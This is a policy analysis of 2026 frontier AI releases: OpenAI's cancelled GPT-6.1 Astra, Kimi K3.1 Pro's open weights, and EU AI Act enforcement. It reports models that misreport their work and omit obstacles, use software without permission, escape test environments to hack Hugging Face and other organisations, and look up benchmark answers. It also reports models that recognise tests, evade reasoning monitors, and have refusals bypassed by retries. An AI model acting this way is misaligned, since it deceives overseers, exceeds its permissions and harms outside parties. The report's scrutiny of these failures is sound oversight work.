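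That earlier episode also makes it more credible that OpenAI cancelled the launch for safety reasons. OpenAI had promised afterwards to let problems such as deception block a launch, and this time it gave up one planned for the following month.

It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but that doesn't show that the safety staff could have stopped the launch without the agreement of OpenAI's leaders. This matters for judging the company's safety culture, because safety staff who had the power to block this model could block another one over the leaders' objections, but if the leaders decided, the outcome next time might depend on how badly they wanted the product.

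OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to drop the model. Few companies would want to pay for an assistant that misreports its work and uses software without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic were already investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their agents had misbehaved, Mills noted, and another public failure would have been expensive for OpenAI. A company with little interest in safety might therefore have made the same choice, though this doesn't make OpenAI's safety concern insincere, because an unreliable model is both a bad product and a dangerous one.

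### Whether staff kept using the model

Cancelling a release protects customers, but the model can still cause harm if its developer keeps running it for its own purposes. OpenAI had learned this over the summer, when its models got out of a testing environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the AI company. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had never released or publicly named. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026).

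OpenAI said that, based on later tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That is reassuring about the products, but it also means a model inside the company could do something the customer version probably couldn't.

OpenAI tightened its internal rules in August, while preparing GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, OpenAI paused some work on its models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

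If OpenAI applied the August rules to GPT-6.1 Astra, its staff tested the model under better protection than they would have had in the spring. Jain said that the company wanted its model development to be safe "whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users". This is the right principle, but it leaves open whether OpenAI switched GPT-6.1 Astra off, kept it for research or went on letting staff use it for other work. A developer might have a good reason to keep a deceptive model so that researchers can study why it deceives people, but using it to write the company's code would be much harder to defend.

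### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation, and presented the new model mainly as better and cheaper. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also cut the price of input and output by 20%.

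The safety results were less impressive. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card OpenAI published on the day of the release. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles the deception OpenAI had found in September. It had also become less resistant to jailbreaks during development, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse.

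These results compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model OpenAI had released. Customers can tell from them that the new model behaves roughly as well as the older one, but not how much better it behaves than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A comparison with that model would show more directly how far OpenAI had reduced the deception.

Two other findings make the alignment scores harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In June, METR had warned that a future model might appear to behave better only because it had learned to avoid detection. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, since he expected the tests to become more misleading as models improved. He may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI had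 also strengthened its monitoring. He accepted that monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber risk, as it had GPT-6 Astra. It was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the company's High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI responded with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The new cyber safeguards were strict enough that they might interfere with some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). OpenAI had been using the model internally, with controls similar to those on the public version.

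In testing for biological risks, outside evaluators found a fault in time for OpenAI to fix it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes 18 days of work, from first access on October 26 to a final report on November 13. One test measured whether the model would help someone get past the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

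SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of the requests. Every version with full production safeguards had refused them throughout, so ordinary customers would have been protected without the update. The update still mattered because an attacker might get around the classifiers, and OpenAI could switch the classifiers off for trusted users.

But OpenAI kept changing the model until shortly before the launch. Early reviewers complained it got stuck in loops, stopped tasks too soon and gave confusing answers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If some of these changes came after November 13, SecureBio's results may not describe exactly the model customers received.

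### Whether the checks worked in time

The checks on GPT-6.1 Astra clearly worked for customers. OpenAI found serious faults before anyone could buy the model and changed what it did as a result. Many safety tests have no such effect, since a developer can run a test, publish the result and still release the model on the planned day.

Critics could reasonably answer that OpenAI found the problem late. By then it was planning to sell the model within weeks, and its researchers had already been targets of the deception. A developer that tests a model repeatedly during training can stop or correct it sooner. Outsiders would need to know when the first warning signs appeared and how widely staff were using the model by then. OpenAI acted promptly if the signs first appeared in the last tests before launch, but if they had been visible for weeks while staff used the model for ordinary work, the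 cancellation came much too late to protect the company itself.

Some problems are hard to find early. A half-trained model may not be capable enough to deceive anyone, and some faults appear only in long working sessions, as with Mythos Preview. Internal testing is supposed to find such problems before customers do, but it is safe only if the developer restricts what the model can access. The Hugging Face break-in had shown a few months earlier that OpenAI's restrictions could fail.

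How much OpenAI lost by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also depends on how it made GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received a version of the new model just 28 days after OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the old one. OpenAI may have retrained GPT-6.1 Astra and renumbered it, or it may have built GPT-6.2 Astra separately. If it retrained the old model, the cancellation was really a delay of two and a half to seven weeks, depending on the planned date in October.

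OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra during that time, and it released other models in the 6.1 series, including GPT-6.1 Terra, whose safety report it published on October 26 (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI therefore gave up fairly little revenue in the end, although in September it may not have known how soon a replacement would be ready.

The cancellation is better evidence of care than OpenAI's 13-day hold on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI attributed the cancellation to its own test results rather than a government request. But the public learned of it on the day a newspaper reported it. Developers can shelve a model without telling anyone, so counting cancelled launches would favour companies whose decisions leak. Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out either, and outsiders can't tell whether it failed a safety test, wasn't good enough to sell or became part of Gemini 4.

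## Kimi K3.1 Pro and gpt-oss: releases that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and keep adjusting GPT-6.2 Astra until shortly before its launch, because it kept the weights private. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. OpenAI had published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, after postponing the release to run more safety tests.

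### Safeguards that survive a download

For its first 12 days, K3.1 Pro ran under Moonshot's control, so the company could monitor, restrict or withdraw it. After that, only the safeguards built into the model remained. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who have the weights can often undo these safeguards.

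The most common of these is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It can be very weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Removing dangerous material from the training data should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. If the material was removed, an attacker would have to train the model on it, which takes suitable data, some skill and enough computing power.

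A hosted stage is the developer's last chance to correct faults found in real use before people can download the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had planned to publish K3's weights by July 27, so by August it could correct only its hosted copy and later models.

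### What Moonshot removed from training

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model that has already learned general language and code. As Moonshot increased this training, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, and kept the general coding tasks.

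It measured the effect with an internal test of exploit writing. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The programs include the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs many web servers, and their normal protections are switched on. The model passes if, within three attempts, it can make the program run code that the model has chosen. The test therefore measures how well a model can attack a known flaw, not how well it can find new flaws or carry out a complete attack on a network.

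| Model | Share of tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra training would have raised K3's score by 57 percentage points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The published model fails twice as often as the version without the removal, but it still solves four tasks in five. Much of the skill probably comes from general coding ability, which is how Anthropic explained the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. A developer can't remove general coding ability without spoiling the product.

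Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking, which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. It also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, the removal left K3.1 Pro slightly below DeepSeek's model instead of above it. If those figures are right, the published weights gave attackers little that they couldn't already download.

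Later tests make this harder to accept. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to perform at Mythos 5's level on AISI's new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but failed. Ten attempts are too few to show that K3.1 Pro is better, and the networks had no human defenders.

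Moonshot's comparison with public closed models also leaves out the closed models' safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone, but when a customer asked it for an exploit, a weaker model answered. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, even without a jailbreak. It may be no more capable than a closed model that has been on sale for months, but it gives the public much more help with an attack.

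### What the 12 days were for

It is unclear how much safety work Moonshot did between October 23 and November 4. In its launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot promised the weights "by Nov 4" and set no conditions. It had planned a similar gap for K3, which it released on July 16 with the weights due 11 days later, so the wait looks routine for the company. Moonshot had removed the hacking material before the hosted stage began.

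The gap before the weights came out was commercially useful because customers had to use Moonshot's own apps and API, and other companies had time to prepare. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced support for running the model on its chips.

A short hosted stage can still give outside testers a chance to examine a model. In the summer, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before K3's weights were released. AISI's results for K3.1 Pro appeared about five weeks after its weights did, too late to affect the decision to release them. If Moonshot had waited for the results, it would have learned that its model matched one that Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations.

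### OpenAI's test of harmful retraining

OpenAI skipped the public hosted stage with gpt-oss and did its checks before releasing the weights. It first postponed the model in June 2025, when Sam Altman said researchers had found something unexpected and needed more time. On July 11, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and noted that nobody can recall weights after release. OpenAI released two sizes of the model on August 5.

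OpenAI had filtered some material on biological and other mass-casualty weapons out of the training data. It then tested how dangerous a hostile user could make the model by training it further, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, and then to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The team had OpenAI's training tools and expertise, so it was a good stand-in for a well-funded attacker.

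Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its High risk level in both fields. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did, but it didn't substantially extend what was possible with open models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

Outside comparisons mostly agree with OpenAI's summary, though hacking is a partial exception. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked the larger gpt-oss behind two Chinese open models in general ability at the time (Willison, 2025). In a later comparison by CAISI, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the Cybench hacking challenges. The two versions of DeepSeek R1 already available to download solved 35.5% or less, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 solved 73.5%. The comparison covered only a few open models, but it suggests that gpt-oss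 advanced the hacking ability of open models more than OpenAI's summary implies.

Unlike OpenAI's test, Moonshot's figures don't address how easily somebody else could restore the missing skills, because they compare two versions that Moonshot trained itself. A useful test would be to remove the dangerous material and then try to train it back in. But the result would cover only that year's attack methods, and attackers can later combine the same weights with better tools, when the developer can no longer respond.

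Both companies also judged their models partly against what was already public. This is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is available. But if every developer accepts a small increase in danger over the last open model, these can add up to a large increase that nobody decided to allow.

### Arguments for and against open weights

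Open weights make outside scrutiny much easier. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.6, but anyone can test K3.1 Pro without asking Moonshot. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also requires access to the weights. AISI lists practical benefits for users as well, who can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on a version that no company can change or discontinue. The government order that cut customers off from Fable 5 for 19 days couldn't have disabled a downloaded model.

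Many companies use this freedom. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor had built an agent with the help of an earlier Kimi model, that DoorDash used Kimi for some of its simpler work, and that the American AI developer Thinking Machines used it to produce early training data. These companies depend less on the few firms that own the strongest closed models.

As with Llama 3.1 405B, the cost of hardware limits how far open weights spread power. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, makes the same point about data and expertise in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026). The larger gpt-oss runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the smaller one on a good home graphics card. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each, they would need the memory of at least 18 H100s. Most people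 will therefore have to rent K3.1 Pro from a company that can afford the hardware, although they can choose between several.

Renting also makes the model affordable for criminals. AISI's successful attacks with K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each. Moonshot argues that defenders gain as well, especially teams that maintain old software that rarely gets a security review. This is a good argument for tools that find flaws, but fixes can help attackers too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which the open model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

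The case for release was stronger for gpt-oss than for K3.1 Pro. OpenAI had evidence that even a hostile expert couldn't make gpt-oss as capable as a closed model that OpenAI already considered acceptable. K3.1 Pro, without any retraining, matched a model whose full hacking abilities Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders.

### How long a restricted capability stays scarce

When one developer restricts a model, the public will eventually get a similar one with open weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated this delay using a general index of model ability. For each open model, it counted the days from the first public release of a closed model with at least the same score to the publication of the open model's weights.

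| Open-weight model | Days behind closed models when its weights came out |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, because no better open model had appeared. Amazon Ergo, released on December 1, was the best American open model but trailed by about six months. The short delay therefore depends heavily on Chinese developers. If they stopped publishing weights, a restriction in the United States could keep a capability scarce for about twice as long.

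Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI's general index shows an average delay of four months since January 2026. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a delay of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions or similar ones, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may understate how far behind open models are.

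AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, and one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. AISI considered the longer figure less certain because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. In December it concluded that the gap had broadly held.

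These delays are usually measured from a closed model's public release, but a restricted capability exists before then. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, after six weeks of wide internal use. On November 4, anyone could start downloading K3.1 Pro, which matches the slightly stronger Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. So even if Anthropic had never released Fable 5 and no other closed model had caught up, outsiders would have had comparable hacking ability within seven months of the announcement. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it predicted that many other companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months. K3.1 Pro's weights became available five months after that prediction.

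Seven months wasn't enough time for open-source maintainers to patch most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. By November 2, two days before Moonshot published the weights, they had patched only about 12%.

K3.1 Pro still couldn't complete AISI's most difficult simulation, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027. Organisations that get early access to the Astra models' strongest hacking functions may therefore have only a few months to use them before attackers can download a model with similar abilities.

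## Why models reach Europe later

Anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro from the same day. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can instead choose which countries and customers get access, and American companies have often released their models in the European Union last. Outsiders sometimes take the delay as a sign of the company's caution, and sometimes as proof that European rules keep good products out.

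Most of these delays involve one of three EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how companies use personal data, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors. The AI Act regulates AI, but its rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, after most of the best-known delays.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | EU launch | Gap | Main law | Effect on the product |
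| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Already available | Blocked from March 31 to April 28, 2023 | 4 weeks | GDPR | Privacy notice, objection form, age check |
| Bard | March 21, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | 16 weeks | GDPR | More information and controls for users |
| Claude website | July 11, 2023 | May 14, 2024 | 10 months | Probably GDPR | None known |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 20, 2025 | 18 months | GDPR | Text only at first |
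| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 28, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 5 months | DMA | Little or none |
| Multimodal Llama models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers | No end date | GDPR, by Meta's account | Not offered |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Announced June 2026 | No date | Open | DMA | Not yet known |
| Meta's Muse agent | About September 2026 | December 2026 | About 3 months | Unclear | Unclear |

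### Data protection: ChatGPT, Bard, Claude and Meta AI

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had told people too little about how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users and returned four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. The model was much the same and could still make false statements about real people, which the authority had also complained about.

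The GDPR applied in every other EU country too, but ChatGPT stayed online in all of them. A delay therefore depends on both what the law says and whether a regulator acts.

With Bard, the regulator acted before the launch. Google's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission takes the lead on its products. In June 2023 the commission said that Google planned to launch Bard in the EU that week but hadn't supplied the privacy risk assessment it needed to see. Google launched a month later, after giving users more information and more control over their data, and promised the commission a report on Bard's first three months. This was a real safety review, but it covered privacy rather than dangerous abilities, and it took place at the regulator's insistence.

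Bard had been available in Britain since March. Britain kept almost the same data protection law when it left the EU, so the wording of the rules can't have been Google's only reason for waiting.

Anthropic also opened its Claude website to Britain and the United States first, in July 2023, and to the EU ten months later. European businesses could use Claude through the API a few months before the EU launch. Anthropic did not cite any law when it announced that launch. The usual explanation for the delay is data protection, but a young company might also have been slow to arrange support, payments and legal advice for 27 more countries. Europeans started with a better model than Americans had, because Anthropic had replaced Claude 2 with Claude 3 in the meantime.

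Meta's delay was longer and more public. The company wanted to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults, but paused the plan in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It then put off launching its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe, saying that Europeans would get a second-rate product without local data. When it launched the assistant in the EU nine months later, it still hadn't trained the model on EU users' posts, so the missing data had been a reason to prefer waiting but hadn't made a launch impossible. The European version could chat but not generate images. Meta began training on the posts in May 2025, after telling users and letting them object.

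These cases fit the study reported in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). Users got new rights or controls at the end of the delays in Italy and with Bard, while the delay with Claude seems only to have postponed their access.

### Competition law: Apple Intelligence and Siri

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" to let competitors' products work with certain parts of their platforms. For instance, if Apple's assistant can read a phone's screen and control its apps, a rival assistant may have a claim to similar access. These requirements don't depend on how dangerous an AI model is.

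In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU because the Digital Markets Act (DMA) might force it to weaken users' privacy and security. American iPhone owners got the features in October, and those in the EU got them five months later. Mac owners in the EU could use them in October if they set their computers to US English. The DMA's gatekeeper rules covered the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, but not the Mac's.

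This is about as close to a controlled experiment as release dates can provide. Apple withheld the features on one device and offered them to the same people on another, and the main difference was the law. Apple may sincerely have worried about privacy, but a general worry about the features would have applied to Macs too.

Apple gave a similar reason for a new delay in 2026. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reported Apple's claim that EU regulators had rejected every proposal it made for bringing Siri AI to the iPhone and iPad. Apple gave no date for a European launch. The EU blamed Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Each side has a reason to blame the other, since European customers will be annoyed with whichever side they hold responsible.

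### Meta's multimodal Llama models

In July 2024, just after the EU published the AI Act, Meta told Axios that it wouldn't release its upcoming multimodal models (which can handle images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta's concern was the GDPR, not the new Act, and whether the company could legally train on Europeans' data. Meta still released a large text-only Llama model in the EU, and planned to offer the multimodal models in Britain.

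Meta carried out the plan through its licences. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal versions. They could still use products that others had built with those models. Llama 4 came with the same restriction in April 2025, and because every Llama 4 model was multimodal, EU developers had no rights to any of them.

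The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't yet apply to either release. They may still have influenced Meta, because companies with models already on the EU market would have to make them comply by August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta was unhappy with the rules, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the code of practice that explains how to follow them, as PPC Land reported.

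Whatever Meta's motive was, the restriction did not make the models safer. It stopped law-abiding European developers from using them, but anyone outside the EU could still download and alter them, and criminals could ignore the licence and copy the files.

### What the AI Act requires before a release

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so they could do large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

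The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the main duties. A developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders.

These duties are broad, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice with more specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

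The Code's safety chapter, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to have a confirmed safety framework at least two weeks before launching a model in the EU, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about it. The framework must define levels of risk in advance, specify the safeguards for each level, and state who in the company is responsible. It must also describe how any government influences the decision to release a model, which would presumably include arrangements such as the American review of GPT-5.6.

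Before October 15 the developer must also complete a full risk assessment. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, because the Code lets it go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Before the launch, it sends a report on the assessment and its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The law firm BCLP notes that later incidents must be reported quickly: within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

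METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into a sample company policy. Outside evaluators get the most capable form of a model, including one with minimal safeguards, unless the developer has already shown that a similar model is safe. The developer repeats the full assessment of its best models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The draft lists staged access as one possible safeguard, alongside measures such as filtering the training data. The Code therefore allows a staged release without requiring it.

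A developer can launch without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report, so the Act is a weak excuse for a delay of many months. A company that already tests its models carefully could prepare the European paperwork alongside its American launch, and California requires a public report by release day anyway. The work could take much longer for a company with poor testing. CSET judged that the safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time of its publication, so some developers had a lot of work to do to meet it.

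### Limited previews and internal use

Many of these duties depend on when a developer "places" a model on the EU market. Under the Act's definition, which the European Commission (2025) uses in its guidelines, this happens when a company first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. An API, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot and a copy on a customer's own computers all count.

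The definition sets no minimum number of customers and makes no exception for products that a company calls a preview. If a European bank or power company got a restricted model on commercial terms, the developer had probably placed it on the market, even if the public couldn't use it. Google's argument in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a preview would help little under this rule. Giving a model to a government institute purely for testing is a harder case because it may not be a commercial activity.

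A developer that launches first in America may not yet have to give the AI Office a finished assessment or a report while its first customers are all outside the EU. It can release the model, learn from those customers and complete the European documents later. The Commission also lets a developer exclude the EU. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use there, and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, that company becomes responsible under the Act. A clause like the one in Meta's licences can therefore protect a developer legally.

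The rules on internal use are less settled. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act's preamble exempts internal use that does neither. But the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which include nearly every model of concern here.

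*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, examines in detail whether the Act covers internal use. Pistillo points out that California's law explicitly mentions internal use and the AI Act doesn't. He finds it most plausible that the Act applies once a company starts using a system internally, unless the company built the system and uses it only for scientific research. The Act would then cover a model that reviews the company's code or handles its legal work, but not experiments before any such use.

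That reading still leaves a large gap, because one of the phrases it relies on refers to a company's own use "in the Union", and most frontier developers do most of their work in California. The Commission's guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The rules applied from August 2, 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only work with developers informally. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to compel developers to hand over documents, and to evaluate a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

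The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* warned that the EU can fine a company simply for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

The Commission seems in no hurry to use the strongest of these powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to formal measures if those fail. The office may be too short-staffed to do otherwise. The Next Web reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers began. The experts who led the writing of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. They compared the office unfavourably with Britain's AI Security Institute,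 which had hired leading researchers despite having no law to enforce. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office as enforcement began.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns models that escaped during testing, rather than a release. In one case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In the other, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models reached the internet during tests and hacked three outside organisations.

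Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether the models ran in environments they couldn't break out of, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

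By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that the investigations could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether any of the organisations the companies had hacked were in the EU.

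The companies have a serious legal defence. Apollo Research quotes the Act as exempting "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is on the market or in service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so several lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on them. Even Pistillo's fairly broad reading of the Act excludes testing before any deployment.

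However, the Act requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission could also cite its own guidelines, which METR quotes. They treat everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model, with a single lifecycle that starts when the run does. If an unreleased test version came from the same run as a model already on sale in the EU, OpenAI or Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the test version was a research model that had never reached the market. The claim to an exemption would be weaker still for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, if Europeans could use it by then.

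The breadth of the exemption determines how a delayed release affects European oversight. If the exemption is broad, a developer can keep a powerful model in testing for months, with the risks that brings, and the AI Office can do little until the launch. If it is narrow, the office can also ask about the months before the launch. Either way, the office would not clearly have power over a model that a company uses only in the United States and never sells in Europe.

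### European access in 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, all 11 named launch partners in Project Glasswing were headquartered in the United States. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for restricting the model. European banks that had been left out were less pleased with the restriction, and the French company Mistral AI began developing its own model for them.

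Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview within weeks, but EU bodies waited much longer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to discuss the model's risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models. In response to Anthropic, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office could secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

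After months of requests, Anthropic agreed in June to share the model with the EU. On September 10, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had gained access, apparently through ENISA. This was five months after Anthropic announced the model, a long time to go without the best available tool for finding flaws in European public systems.

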